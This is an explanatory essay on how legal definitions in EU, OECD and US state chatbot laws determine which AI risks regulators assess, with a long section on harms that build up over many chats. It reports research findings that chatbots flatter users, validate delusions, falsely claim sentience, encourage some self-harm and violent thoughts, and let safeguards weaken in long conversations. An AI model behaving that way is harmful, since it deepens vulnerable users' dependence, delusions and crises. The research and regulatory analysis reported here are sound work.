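# How legal definitions of AI systems, models, agents and chatbots decide which risks regulators assess

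## How a definition settles what a regulator looks for

Laws on artificial intelligence usually open by defining terms such as "AI system", "general-purpose AI model" or "companion chatbot", and the duties in each law apply only to products that fit its definitions. The wording varies from place to place. Twelve US states have now passed laws on companion chatbots, which are roughly chatbots that can keep up a human-like relationship with a user. Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026), in *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, found significant differences in the products those laws cover, so an app can have legal duties in one state and none in another.

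*Mind The Gap* (2026), a study of eleven legal and policy frameworks that deal with autonomous AI, says of the definitional question, "It is the serious legal analysis," rather than a preliminary to it. This is a little overstated, but it is about right when it comes to which harms anyone has to look for.

### From the definition to a list of harms

A definition identifies a class of products, and the law attaches duties to that class. Only some of those duties require someone to assess risk, which means looking for certain harms before or during use and recording any they find. An assessment duty comes with a list of the harms it covers.

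The EU AI Act, the European Union's general law on AI, applies only to products that meet its definition of an AI system, and it sorts those products into four risk classes, according to the European Commission's answers to common questions. It bans some practices. Providers, the companies that develop and market a system, must run a risk management process if the system is high-risk, as some systems for border control are. Chatbots and "AI social companions" fall into a class with transparency duties, so their providers must let people know that they are talking to a machine. Providers of all other systems have no duties under the Act, and when the Commission prepared its proposal, this last group was estimated to include 85% of AI systems. The high-risk duties for sensitive uses have been postponed to 2 December 2027, according to *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union*, a guide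 by the law firm DLA Piper.

A companion app meets the definition and falls into one of the Act's classes, but that class does not require the provider to find out whether users come to harm. The Act's bans on harmful manipulation do apply to the app, and the Commission notes that complying with them may require safeguards in the design. However, the bans do not require the provider to check whether users are being harmed.

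A harm can go unassessed at three points in this chain. The first is the definition, which may not cover the product. Most state chatbot laws exempt products whose main purpose is not companionship, such as customer service tools, virtual assistants and AI features in video games, according to MultiState's *Trends in State AI Companion Chatbot Laws* (2026).

A product can also meet a law's definition without the law requiring a risk assessment. The Future of Privacy Forum's *The Chatbot Moment* (2026) tracked 98 chatbot bills in 34 states early that year and identified the six most common kinds of provision: transparency, age checks and limits on minors' access, content safety, professional licensing, data protection, and liability. A general duty to assess risk is not among them. Many of the bills require the chatbot to offer a crisis line once a user expresses distress, and none of them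 limits session length.

An assessment duty can also leave a harm off the list of risks it covers. *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* (Levy, 2026) reports that a law California enacted in September 2026 requires chatbot developers to assess a model's risk to children, show how they tried to remove it and submit to an independent audit. This duty is demanding by the standards of this field, but it does not cover risks to adults.

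These failures need different fixes. If a legislature widens its definition to cover more chatbots but keeps the same duty to display a notice, the only change will be that more companies display one.

### Four test products

Four imaginary products, each close to things already on the market, bring out how much turns on the wording.

Product A is a companion app. Its chatbot has a name, a face and a personality, and the provider advertises it as a friend.

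Product B is a general assistant with memory that people use for things like recipes and spreadsheets. A lonely adult talks to it every night for four months, which nobody at the provider planned for. The risk is extended-interaction harm, such as dependence or a reinforced delusion, which builds up over many exchanges. A reviewer who read any single reply might find nothing wrong with it.

Product C is a chatbot inside another service, such as a shop, a game or a social app. Its conversations can start with parcels or quests and move on to personal matters such as the user's divorce. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that chatbots often do several jobs at once, and that many bills leave it unclear when a system "used for customer service" has become something more general. IAPP's *A view from DC as chatbots go mainstream new laws proliferate*, a column from a privacy professionals'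 association, warns that a firm building brand loyalty through its chatbot may easily come under the "companion" provisions of Washington State's new law without intending to.

Product D is an agent, meaning an AI system that pursues a goal over many steps and acts through tools or accounts. It manages a user's mail and accounts for weeks, and by the fifth week the user has stopped checking what it sends. The European Commission says that the EU AI Act has no separate category for agents and that its definitions of systems and models are enough to cover them. That settles whether the Act applies, but it does little to settle what anyone should assess. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) notes that an agent's risks often emerge in new settings or as it gains new powers to act, and may have little to do with the purpose its provider intended. Product D's legal label is the same whether it has access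 to a calendar or a bank account.

### Six kinds of test

A definition needs a test for which products it covers. *Chatbot Definitional Approaches* (Gluck and Fryc, 2026) groups the tests in US chatbot bills by type, and *Chatbot laws* (Eichen and Leong, 2026) does something similar for the laws that passed. Adding computing power, a test used in the rules on large models, brings the total to six main types.

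| Kind of test | What decides whether the law applies | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Technology | How developers built the product | A Nebraska bill limited to chatbots that use generative AI |
| Capability | What the product can do | California's law on chatbots able to simulate a social relationship, whatever the marketing |
| Observed behaviour | What the product does in use | New York's law on chatbots that remember past talks, ask unprompted questions and keep up personal dialogue |
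| Declared purpose | What the developer designed or marketed it for | The GUARD Act, a federal bill on chatbots meant to simulate emotional relationships |
| Place of deployment | Who can reach it, and where | Colorado's law on conversational services open to the general public |
| Scale or computing power | How many people use it, or how much computation went into training it | A Utah bill whose conditions include a million monthly users |

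Each test depends on different evidence. The declared-purpose test relies mostly on the provider's advertising and design documents, which are easy for a regulator to check and for a provider to rewrite. This test clearly covers Product A but doesn't cover Product B unless someone sells it as a friend.

A capability test brings Product B back into scope, since a good general assistant can hold a warm conversation even if nobody advertises it. The test may also cover many other products, including the tutoring tools and wellness apps that the Future of Privacy Forum mentions. A behaviour test looks like the best match for those four months of nightly talk, because it depends on memory and personal dialogue. But applying it requires observing the product over several sessions, and the conditions are cumulative. Under most bills that follow the New York model, a product must also ask unprompted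 questions about the user's emotions to be covered, according to Gluck and Fryc. An assistant that remembers everything but waits for the user to bring up emotions might therefore fall outside the definition.

Tests of scale exclude small products that may still pose risks. A companion app with fifty thousand devoted users would fall below Utah's threshold of one million. *Regulating AI Agents* raises the same objection to laws that cover only large developers, since a smaller company can also build or deploy a highly capable agent.

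### Over-inclusion and under-inclusion

*Defining the scope of AI regulations* (Schuett, 2019) uses the standard terms for the two ways a definition can have the wrong scope. A definition is over-inclusive if it covers cases that need no regulation given the law's objective, and under-inclusive if it omits cases that should be covered. *Nobody Knows What a Robot Is* (Alden and Michael, 2026) illustrates both. A law aimed at warehouse robots is over-inclusive if it also covers robot vacuum cleaners. A law on humanoid robots is under-inclusive if it exempts a machine with the same weaknesses because it rolls on wheels instead of walking.

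Wang and Barocas (2025) argue in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that a definition based on a threshold of computing power can both cover harmless climate modelling and miss a misinformation bot that needs very little computation. They also worry that developers could avoid regulation by switching techniques, as seed producers did under EU rules on genetically modified crops. Those rules targeted one technique, recombinant DNA, so producers used chemicals and radiation to cause random mutations instead. The resulting crops had commercially useful traits and possibly posed equal or greater risk, but fell outside the rules.

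A chatbot provider could similarly try to escape the definition by removing whichever feature triggers it, such as unprompted questions. Whether that improves the product or merely evades the law depends on whether the feature was causing harm. With crops, the technique was mostly irrelevant to harm, but a chatbot's memory and unprompted questions may well contribute to users' dependence. If they do, a provider that removes them to escape the law still reduces some of the harm the law was meant to prevent.

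### Models and systems

The distinction between an AI model and an AI system also decides which part of a product regulators examine. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (Sun, Parker and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 896 academic papers and more than 80 regulatory and technical documents and found this distinction badly blurred. It proposes that a model consists of trained parameters and the architecture needed to run them, while a system consists of one or more models, an interface to the outside world, and the configuration that connects these with any other components. This agrees with recital 97 of the EU AI Act, reproduced in *AI Act Documents*, which describes models as essential components that become systems only with further parts, such as a user interface.

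On this account, the system includes the stored instructions that give Product A its persona and the memory that carries Product B's conversation from one night to the next. An evaluator who sends questions one at a time to the model alone tests neither. Wang and Barocas similarly conclude that tests of a model in isolation cannot adequately reveal concrete harms, but their reason is that the setting changes with every use.

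Courts have already had to decide whether to attribute a chatbot's output to the underlying model or to the app built on it. In September 2025 a Shanghai court convicted the two developers of AlienChat, a subscription chatbot app, of producing obscene materials for profit. The app ran on another company's language model, and the developers argued that explicit text was an inherent property of that model. According to Sun and colleagues, the court looked instead at the developers' own choices: the changes they made to the system's instructions, the safety settings and the design of the interaction.

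Product labels don't help much in finding the boundary between model and system. OpenAI published a "model card" for GPT-3 and moved to "system cards" from GPT-4 onward, while Google DeepMind's "model card" for Gemini 3 Pro describes safety filters that belong to the product. Sun and colleagues leave open whether the tools an agent uses are part of the system, which matters a good deal for Product D.

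### What makes a good definition

Schuett draws six requirements for legal definitions from EU and US law and from good drafting practice. A definition should not cover cases that don't need regulation, which would be disproportionate, or miss cases that do, which would make the regulation less effective. It should be precise enough for people to tell whether it applies to them, as the EU principle of legal certainty and the US doctrine against vague statutes require. Non-experts should be able to understand it, and officials should be able to apply it with little effort, using information they normally have. It should also remain usable as technology changes.

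Sun and colleagues add that each element of a definition should correspond to something observable or documented. They also recommend that the statute set only the outer boundary and leave narrower categories to guidance or standards, which are easier to revise.

These requirements conflict. Precise terms go out of date quickly, flexible ones are vague, and a number that any official can check, such as a count of users, may have little to do with the harm. That is one reason some lawyers distrust attempts to define AI in law. Casey and Lemley (2020), in *You Might Be a Robot*, note that "disastrous" definitions written for one target have already been applied to others. They would prefer courts to decide case by case what counts as a robot. Failing that, they want short-term, contingent definitions written by regulators instead of legislators. But a court normally rules after the injury,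 and an assessment duty has to bind a company beforehand, so the company needs to know in advance that it is covered.

### Defining by risk instead of by technology

Schuett proposes dropping the term "AI" from the scope of a law and starting from the risk the law is meant to reduce. Legislators would name the main sources of that risk: how developers make a system, what people use it for, and what it can do. In Schuett's example, a law might cover facial recognition systems for law enforcement that use supervised learning (training on labelled examples). Schuett called the term "AI" an "empty shell" in the context of the Commission's 2021 draft of the EU AI Act, because the draft's annexes, which listed techniques and high-risk uses, largely determined what the law covered.

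This is a clear improvement on asking what AI is. But by Schuett's own scoring, definitions based on techniques, applications or capabilities are each under-inclusive on their own, and Schuett's remedy is to combine them. Combining conditions makes a definition more precise and less over-inclusive, but it can't make it less under-inclusive, because every added condition excludes more products. Harms that nobody is assessing call for a broader definition, not a narrower one.

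Wang and Barocas also want regulators to focus on uses and consequences. They would allow technical thresholds only where rules about uses are demonstrably impractical, where the risk is severe, plausible and attributable to the technology, and where the benefits outweigh the harm done by a crude rule. But they acknowledge why regulators keep turning to such thresholds. The developer of a system for screening job applicants knows what to test because the system has one task, whereas a general-purpose model has no particular task, and its applications share little except technical properties like size and computation. Product B has this problem, since it became nightly company for a lonely person only because one user chose to use it that way.

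Kaminski (2023) raises a deeper objection in *Regulating the Risks of AI*, questioning the use of risk regulation itself. Kaminski argues that regulators who take this approach tend to assume people will adopt a technology, and then try to fix it. The approach works best on problems that officials can count. It can make policy decisions look like technical ones, and it hides harms that are hard to measure, along with some of the people who suffer them. Four months of growing dependence could easily be missed in this way, because there is no single moment of injury and no obvious unit for measuring the harm.

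*Intimacy as Service, Harm as Externality* (2026) notes that companion apps affect mental health but are not legally medical devices, and that they foster the kind of dependency associated with social media but are not regulated as social media. Rules about what a chatbot may say cover only the most acute harms, such as encouraging violence or dismissing a user in crisis. According to the study, all of these approaches omit the user's perspective, so it starts by asking users which harms they would name.

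## Harms that build up over many conversations

A regulator can sensibly start by asking users which harms they would name, but it has to define those harms before requiring companies to assess them. *Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) provides most of a definition. Under it, an AI companion harms people if it leaves them worse off overall than they would have been without it, or with a more responsibly designed one. Merely failing to help them does not count as harm. The paper counts any AI system that provides companionship as a companion, whatever its designer intended, so the definition covers both Product A, the companion app, and Product B, the general assistant with memory.

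Extended-interaction harm is harm in this sense that results from the course of many exchanges and may not be visible in any single response. It differs from the harm caused by one bad answer, such as one that gives the wrong dose of a medicine, which can injure someone by itself and which an expert can spot by reading it.

Harms that build up over many conversations also differ from deception about being human, because people can know they are talking to a machine and still be harmed. *A Life of Its Own* (Feng, Xiao and Shen, 2026) reports interviews with ten people who had built or modified their own AI companions. They understood the timers and memory files behind the companion's behaviour but still felt it made choices of its own. They would have learned nothing new from a notice that the companion was an AI.

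Misuse is also a separate problem, in which the user wants harmful output and safeguards are supposed to stop them from getting it. Product B's lonely user isn't trying to get around the safeguards.

### The forms it takes

Emotional dependence means that a user needs the chatbot and feels distressed without it. Knox and colleagues speculate that one cause of harm is that these relationships have no natural end. Some users of the companion app Replika report guilt and shame at the thought of deleting their chatbot.

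People who depend on an assistant can withdraw from other people, but withdrawal can also happen without dependence. Someone who asks an assistant for a recipe instead of phoning their mother misses a conversation with her, whether or not they feel anything for the assistant.

Psychiatrists generally define a delusion as a fixed belief that does not change in light of conflicting evidence. A chatbot can reinforce a delusion by agreeing with it or elaborating on it. As a suicidal user's messages become more despairing, a chatbot may keep offering comfort without ever directing them to help or, at worst, may encourage their suicidal thinking. Several lawsuits allege that chatbot use contributed to suicides.

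The gradual weakening of a model's safeguards in long chats is a change in the product rather than an injury to the user, but this section includes it because it makes the other harms more likely. For example, a model may challenge a false belief in the first message but go along with it by the hundredth.

### The feedback loop

Dohnány, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues (2025) explain in *Technological folie à deux* how a chatbot can reinforce a belief through a feedback loop between the user's biases and its own. Their example begins with someone whose team did not invite them to lunch.

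1. The user states a belief, for instance that the team left them out on purpose.
2. The chatbot validates the belief. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings, and people tend to prefer replies that agree with them, so the models learn sycophancy, a tendency to agree with users and flatter them.
3. Memory carries the exchange forward. The model receives the whole conversation so far each time it produces a reply, and a memory feature can bring the same material into next week's conversation.
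4. The next exchange starts from there. The user is surer than before, because something that sounds knowledgeable and impartial has agreed, and the chatbot now has a history of agreement to build on.

The memory step can store the model's own inferences about the user and the relationship, as well as what the user said. Feng and colleagues also read the code of twelve open-source projects and found that companions store such inferences more often than assistants do. A model could therefore use a guess it made in March as background for a conversation in June.

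Dohnány and colleagues tested the loop in 300 simulated conversations between two copies of GPT-4o-mini, one playing the user and the other the chatbot. A third copy rated each message for paranoia. Paranoia in the chatbot's messages predicted paranoia in the user's next message (a coefficient of 0.374), and paranoia in the user's messages predicted paranoia in the chatbot's (0.450). The study is little more than a proof of concept, because the model is small and old, it played both parts, and the researchers had told the chatbot which persona to adopt, in some cases one that reinforced paranoia.

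*Rethinking AI Psychosis* (2026) objects to the term *folie à deux*, which psychiatrists used for a delusion that a person with psychosis passes on to someone close to them, because a chatbot has no psychosis to pass on. The objection is fair, but the loop between user and chatbot works the same way whatever it is called. The paper also makes a more serious point, which is that without systematic research, nobody knows what most of the people in the reported cases are suffering from.

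### Why careful reasoning doesn't protect the user

*A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (Batista and Griffiths, 2026) shows mathematically that even a perfectly rational user can get caught in this loop if they don't realise how the chatbot selects its evidence.

Suppose the user has seen some evidence $d_0$ and gives each possible explanation $h$ the probability $p(h|d_0)$. The user settles on one explanation, $h^*$, and tells the chatbot. An unbiased chatbot would ignore $h^*$ and supply new evidence drawn from the way the world really works, and after enough rounds the user would favour the explanation closest to the truth. A sycophantic chatbot instead supplies evidence that fits what the user said, so that $d_1$ comes from $p(d|h^*)$. The user takes it for independent evidence and applies Bayes' rule:

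$$p(h|d_0,d_1) = \frac{1}{Z}\,p(h|d_0)\,p(d_1|h)$$

Here $Z$ is how likely $d_1$ seemed to the user beforehand, averaged over all the explanations in proportion to their probability.

To find the average result, weight each possible $d_1$ by how likely the chatbot is to produce it. That likelihood is $\sum_{h^*} p(d_1|h^*)\,p(h^*|d_0)$, which is $Z$ again. The two cancel, leaving

$$\mathbb{E}[p(h|d_0,d_1)] = p(h|d_0)$$

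A large group of such users would therefore learn nothing on average, but each user keeps receiving evidence that fits their own hypothesis $h^*$ and grows more confident in it, whether or not it is true.

Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2026) reach a similar result with their own model in *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians*. The modeled user's delusional spiral persists when the chatbot cannot make false claims, and also when the user knows that it may be sycophantic. If real users behave like the modeled user, neither accuracy rules nor warning labels will be enough to prevent it.

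Batista and Griffiths then tested their account on 557 people, who had to work out the rule behind the numbers 2-4-6 over three rounds with a chatbot. The rule was that all three numbers are even, but a typical wrong guess is narrower, such as "increases by 2". When the chatbot drew further examples at random from sequences of even numbers, 29.5% of participants found the rule. With ordinary GPT-5.1, which had no instructions about which examples to pick, 5.9% found it, close to the 8.4% for a version told to confirm each guess. Average confidence, on a scale of 0 to 100, fell by 56.8 points with random examples and rose by 5.4 with the ordinary chatbot.

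Every example the confirming version was told to give also obeyed the true rule, so a fact-checker would have found no errors. But the study has limitations. The median participant spent 5.4 minutes on a number puzzle with nothing at stake, and misplaced confidence about a puzzle is very different from a delusion. Participants in the random group were also more likely to leave before giving a final rating.

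### Sycophantic advice about real disputes

The best evidence on personal advice comes from *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026). Across 11 models, chatbots endorsed users' actions 49% more often than people did. The models also sided with the writer in 51% of 2,000 Reddit posts where readers had judged the writer to be in the wrong.

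Three experiments with 2,405 participants then measured the effects of such advice. In one, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their own lives in an eight-turn chat. Those who talked to the sycophantic model rated themselves about 25% more in the right and about 10% less willing to make amends than those who talked to the non-sycophantic one. They also trusted the model more and were 13% more inclined to return to it, which gives developers a reason not to correct the sycophancy. In another experiment, whether participants were told that the advice came from a person or an AI made no significant difference to its influence on their judgement.

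Each experiment lasted one session, so the results don't measure any build-up over repeated sessions. The experiments also compared approval with disapproval and included no neutral adviser, so it is hard to tell how much of the gap came from flattery and how much from criticism. Developers have since replaced some of the models tested, including GPT-4o and the Llama 3 family.

"Sycophancy" is a loose term. *Characterizing the spiral*, a review of AI-associated delusions, notes that people use it to mean validating a belief, elaborating on it, gushing, or mirroring the user's emotions. A company could reduce gushing without reducing validation.

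### Loneliness and heavy use

Chatbot users report benefits including greater happiness, insight without judgement and fewer suicidal thoughts, according to Dohnány and colleagues. *Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) cites experimental evidence that talking to an AI companion can reduce loneliness for a while, particularly when users feel heard. It also cites research on longer use, which found that people turned to companions because they were lonely, but that continued use could deepen their disconnection.

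Studies that follow users over time tend to link chatbot use to harm. Dohnány and colleagues summarise two studies from OpenAI and MIT that linked high chatbot use to more loneliness, isolation and emotional dependence, mainly among the most isolated participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 439 people twice and found that sustained companionship with a chatbot predicted lower well-being through less contact with other people. However, people whose social lives are already shrinking may choose to use chatbots more.

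Randomised trials deal with that problem, and their results are mixed. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) describes a trial in which 183 people spent 21 days either chatting daily with an AI companion or playing word games. Chatting had no overall effect on loneliness or on relationships with other people.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) blocked access to AI assistants for 625 people who used ChatGPT for at least 15 minutes a day. One group lost access for two weeks and the other for a single day. Loneliness fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation more in the two-week group, and those participants saw more people in person. Two weeks after the block ended, they were still less lonely than the one-day group.

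The effect is small, and mood and broader well-being did not change. The trial also has weaknesses. Participants knew which group they were in and reported their own loneliness. All had agreed beforehand to give up AI for $40 a week, and more people dropped out of the one-day group (25.7%) than the two-week group (14.1%).

Still, this is the most important result here for anyone drafting a definition, because most participants weren't using ChatGPT for company. Productivity was the most frequent use for 84.4% of participants, and relationships or personal reflection made up only 3.2% of the topics in the conversations they shared. Zhao and colleagues suggest that AI help replaces small exchanges with other people, and some participants described asking family or colleagues for things they would otherwise have asked an AI. If that is right, Product B could make its user lonelier without a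 single emotional conversation, and a law that covers only simulated friendship would miss this harm.

The two trials don't necessarily conflict. One gave people a companion for three weeks, while the other took an assistant away from people who had built habits around it. The effect on loneliness was larger for people with older accounts but did not vary with daily minutes of use.

Sycophancy may also contribute to social withdrawal. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) compared sycophantic AI with neutral and challenging versions and found the effect stated in its title. After weeks of talking to an AI that readily agrees with them, people may find it more tiring to talk to friends who disagree.

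### Delusion and crisis

*Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) is the closest look at delusions in real chatbot conversations. It covers 391,562 messages from the chat logs of 19 people who reported psychological harm from chatbots. The researchers used a language model to label the messages and checked a sample by hand.

More than 80% of the chatbots' messages showed signs of sycophancy, and in 21.2% the chatbot misrepresented itself as sentient. Users expressed suicidal thoughts in 69 messages. The chatbots often acknowledged the user's feelings, but in a small number of cases they encouraged self-harm. When users disclosed violent thoughts, the chatbots encouraged them in a third of cases. Declarations of romantic interest and claims of sentience were much more common in longer conversations.

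These are detailed records of conversations that went badly, but they can't be used to estimate how often that happens, because the participants came forward believing they had been harmed and the researchers excluded logs without signs of delusion. Moore and colleagues also caution that talk of romance might prolong a conversation or merely result from a long one. OpenAI has published estimates of how many of its users show signs of mental health problems such as suicidal intentions, but it isn't possible to tell from these estimates whether the chatbot made those users worse, helped them, or was just where they disclosed their problems.

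Simulations let researchers control the conditions of a conversation, but they don't involve real users. For *Lost in Delusion*, Aquilina, Nihalani and colleagues (2026) created 30 fictional users from 40 case reports and ran 4,200 conversations of 16 turns with six models. Each conversation moved from small talk to thoughts of self-harm or of harming others. The researchers tested every fictional user with and without a delusion, keeping the level of distress the same.

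When the user was deluded, three smaller open models confirmed the delusion at least partly in 53–61% of their turns. Llama-3.3-70B did so in 41%, and Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.5 in less than 5%. The models recognised distress about as often whether or not the user was deluded, but some were up to 4.5 times less likely to direct a deluded user to help. Telling a model to assess the user's distress before replying did not fix this.

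The differences between models suggest that developers can prevent much of this harm, at least over 16 turns. A chatbot was more likely to fail the further it had already accepted the user's premises, but how warmly it responded to the user's feelings did not predict failure. This matches clinical advice to acknowledge the distress of a person with psychosis without endorsing the belief.

Other tests suggest that safeguards wear down as conversations get longer. Cheng, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *The Slow Drift of Support*, argue that filters now easily catch obviously dangerous words, and that the real danger is a model gradually crossing boundaries as it tries to comfort the user. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, used a persistently hostile simulated user, which is closer to misuse, and found that the share of safe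 responses fell from 85–100% at the first turn to 15–44% by depth 101.

### What a test would have to measure

Many safety tests send a model one message and score the reply. A scorer who sees only the reply "You were right to trust your instincts" must give it the same mark on the first night as on the ninetieth, when the user has stopped answering their sister's calls. Averaging the marks or looking for the worst one can't reveal the difference, because both replies got the same mark.

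A test like this also begins with an empty history, so it doesn't cover how the model behaves after weeks of agreeing with a user. Some of the harm also doesn't show up in transcripts. In the recipe example, the recipe was fine, but a phone call that would otherwise have happened didn't.

Longer tests are an improvement. *CompanionSafe* (2026) generates 1,300 dialogues at each of four lengths, from one turn to seven, so evaluators can compare how risk changes with length. But seven turns cover one evening at most. Even Aquilina and colleagues scored each reply with no more than three earlier turns as context. A test for extended-interaction harm has to measure change over time, and each form of harm needs its own measure.

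| Form of harm | What to measure | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Emotional dependence | How often the user returns, and distress when the chatbot is unavailable | The same user's earlier months |
| Withdrawal from others | Loneliness and the number of people seen in person | Similar users without access |
| Reinforced delusion | The user's certainty, and how many of their premises the chatbot has accepted | A matched user without the delusion |
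| Weakened safeguards | The share of safe responses late in a conversation | The same model's first response |
| Worsening suicidal crisis | Whether the chatbot directs the user to help as the danger grows | Its response to the same disclosure at the start |

*Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), a study of young adults, found that existing scales of AI dependence did not match participants' own reports of whether they were dependent. The dependent group differed from the others in how often they used chatbots and how much their use had grown, but not in how long their sessions lasted. Legislators have tended to worry about long sessions, but a reminder to take a break after three hours would not reach someone who opens the app forty times a day for two minutes each time.

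The test also has to cover the whole system, with its memory switched on. Feng and colleagues point out that code, prompts and default settings, which users can't see in conversation, determine what a companion records about a user and whether it may message someone who has stopped writing to it. Products that seem alike in a chat can therefore behave very differently between chats.

Simulated users can't become lonely, so some of these measures would require a company to follow real users, with their consent and a comparison group. Even then it would miss some cases, because people use chatbots in more ways than any test can anticipate. Dohnány and colleagues therefore propose a public reporting system, like the UK's "yellow card" scheme for side effects of medicines, through which users, teachers and therapists could report new kinds of harm.

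## "AI system": the widest category

In the EU, any duty to look for harms like these depends first on whether something is an "AI system" under the AI Act, a very wide category that includes spam filters and medical scanners as well as chatbots. Article 3(1) defines the term in one sentence, and the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) divide that sentence into seven elements.

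| Element of Article 3(1) | What it requires | What it excludes |
|---|---|---|
| "a machine-based system" | Hardware and software that compute, including quantum and even biological computers | Almost nothing |
| "designed to operate with varying levels of autonomy" | Some independence from human involvement | Tools that a person operates by hand throughout |
| "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment" | Nothing, because "may" makes it optional | Nothing |
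| "for explicit or implicit objectives" | A goal, whether the developer stated it or an observer could deduce it | Almost nothing |
| "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs" | Machine learning, or logic applied to encoded knowledge | Software that only follows rules people wrote |
| "such as predictions, content, recommendations, or decisions" | An output of roughly these kinds | Very little |
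| "can influence physical or virtual environments" | An effect on objects or digital spaces | Very little |

A program that waits for someone to type a question and then produces its own answer is autonomous enough to meet the definition. For extended-interaction harm, it matters more that adaptiveness is optional, because no other element concerns change over time. The European Commission explains adaptiveness as self-learning that can make a system respond differently to the same input. An assistant whose memory changes its replies over four months does something similar, whether or not that counts as self-learning.

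That leaves inference. Engineers usually use the word for the moment when a trained model produces an output, but the Commission reads "infers how to" as also covering the way developers build the system. Poretschkin and Naeven (2026), in *When Do Data-Driven Systems Exhibit the Capability to Infer?*, grade systems that learn from data by how much the data shape the route from input to output:

- At level 0, people write every rule and the data change nothing.
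- At level 1, people choose a formula, such as $h(x) = ax^2 + bx + c$, and the data only set the values of $a$, $b$ and $c$. Ordinary regression belongs here.
- At level 2, the data select among alternatives that people listed in advance.
- At level 3, the data build the structure itself, as when an algorithm learns a tree of yes-or-no questions.
- At level 4, the data also determine the internal representations the system works with. Large language models belong here.

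Level 0 is outside the legal definition, and levels 3 and 4 are fairly clearly inside. Levels 1 and 2 are uncertain, which matters a great deal to banks. Poretschkin and Naeven built two credit scorecards from the same 150,000 records. For the first, an algorithm chose the income bands and other cut-off points (level 3). For the second, people chose them by hand and used regression only to set the weights (level 1). The Act might therefore cover the first scorecard but not the second. Yet the two performed almost equally well, scoring 0.8517 and 0.8502 on a standard measure of how well a score separates defaulters from other borrowers, where 1 is perfect, so an applicant would hardly notice which one the bank was using.

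### The OECD's wording and California's version

The EU took most of this wording from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mainly wealthy countries. The OECD's *What is AI?* explains that its members revised their definition in 2023, dropping the condition that humans define a system's objectives and adding "content" to the list of outputs. Both changes suit language models, whose training data can give them objectives that the engineers never wrote down.

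The OECD acknowledges that there is no clear line between AI and other software, and expects regulators to add criteria when they apply its definition in a particular setting. Many regulators have copied its wording. Sun and colleagues traced most regulatory and standards definitions back to the OECD's frameworks, and found that they contain the same ambiguities.

The EU adopted this wording after dropping the list of techniques in the Commission's 2021 draft. That list included general statistical methods, and critics objected that it would have covered a lot of conventional software. According to Poretschkin and Naeven, a later draft from the Council, which represents the member states' governments, named logistic regression as a form of machine learning. The Commission's guidelines now seem to exclude the technique from the definition of AI.

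California adopted a definition similar to the OECD's in AB 2885. Governor Newsom signed the bill on 28 September 2024, as reported in Workplace Privacy Report's *California Seeks to Have Consistent Definition of Artificial Intelligence* (2024). The law omits the OECD's reference to adaptiveness and its list of example outputs, and it covers any "engineered or machine-based system" that can infer how to generate outputs. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 2885* (2024) attributes the words "engineered or" to a federal standards body and suggests they might help the law cover future computers made from living tissue.

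The committee was concerned that 63 bills and resolutions in that session mentioned AI, and many had their own definitions. AB 2885 would give them a common starting definition, which each bill could then narrow. So California's definition, like the OECD's, does not by itself require anyone to assess anything.

California and the EU may still differ on older kinds of AI. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection explained inference only in terms of models that learn from training, while the EU Act also covers systems that reason from knowledge people have encoded. An expert system, a program that applies specialists' rules to new cases, therefore fits the EU definition more easily than California's.

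### What the Commission leaves out

Recital 12, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, says the definition should not cover systems based on "rules defined solely by natural persons to automatically execute operations". The European Commission turns this into four groups of software that fall outside:

- Systems that improve or speed up mathematical optimisation, such as machine learning that helps a satellite network allocate bandwidth.
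- Basic data processing, such as a database filter, an ordinary spreadsheet or a chart of last month's sales.
- Classical heuristics, meaning rules of thumb for finding a good enough answer, as in a chess program that scores positions without having learned from past games.
- Simple prediction, such as forecasting tomorrow's temperature from last week's average.

The Commission's reason is that such systems have only a limited capacity to analyse patterns and adjust their own output. It adds that, for the optimisation group, many years of established use may indicate that a system does only basic data processing.

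Excluding spreadsheets from the Act is sensible, but the reasoning becomes inconsistent when applied to harder cases. The law blog Data Protection Report points out that expert systems count as AI even though people wrote their rules, while heuristic programs are excluded because they follow predefined rules. It suggests that the real distinction may be between complex and basic rules, but the Commission doesn't define the boundary between them.

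The chess example is also odd, because the European Commission includes "search and optimisation methods" in its list of AI techniques, and the type of chess program it excludes works by searching through possible moves. The OECD, by contrast, uses Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, to illustrate how a hand-built AI system can reason.

Poretschkin and Naeven found a contradiction in the treatment of regression. Recital 12 treats the capacity to infer as going beyond basic data processing, but paragraph 42 of the guidelines says that certain models can infer without going beyond it. Paragraph 42 is also about systems that speed up methods like regression, which isn't what a bank does when it uses regression to score a borrower.

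Simple prediction systems also fall outside the category because of their performance, even if they use machine learning. But Article 3(1) doesn't mention performance, and poor performance is a strange reason to exempt a system that makes decisions about people. *Are Algorithm Registers Transparent?* (2026), a study of public lists of government algorithms, reports a concern from Soizic Pénicaud and IA Ciudadana that excluding rule-based automation would leave out risky scoring and eligibility systems. The OECD cautions that simple systems can also be risky, though they may be easier to check.

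None of this has changed much since 2025. The European Commission issued a first version of the guidelines on 6 February of that year. In April the law firm Orrick noted, in *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), that the Commission had approved but not formally adopted them. The Commission adopted them on 29 July. The adopted text, which appears to be the current one, still contains the passages on regression, expert systems and heuristics that Data Protection Report had criticised in draft.

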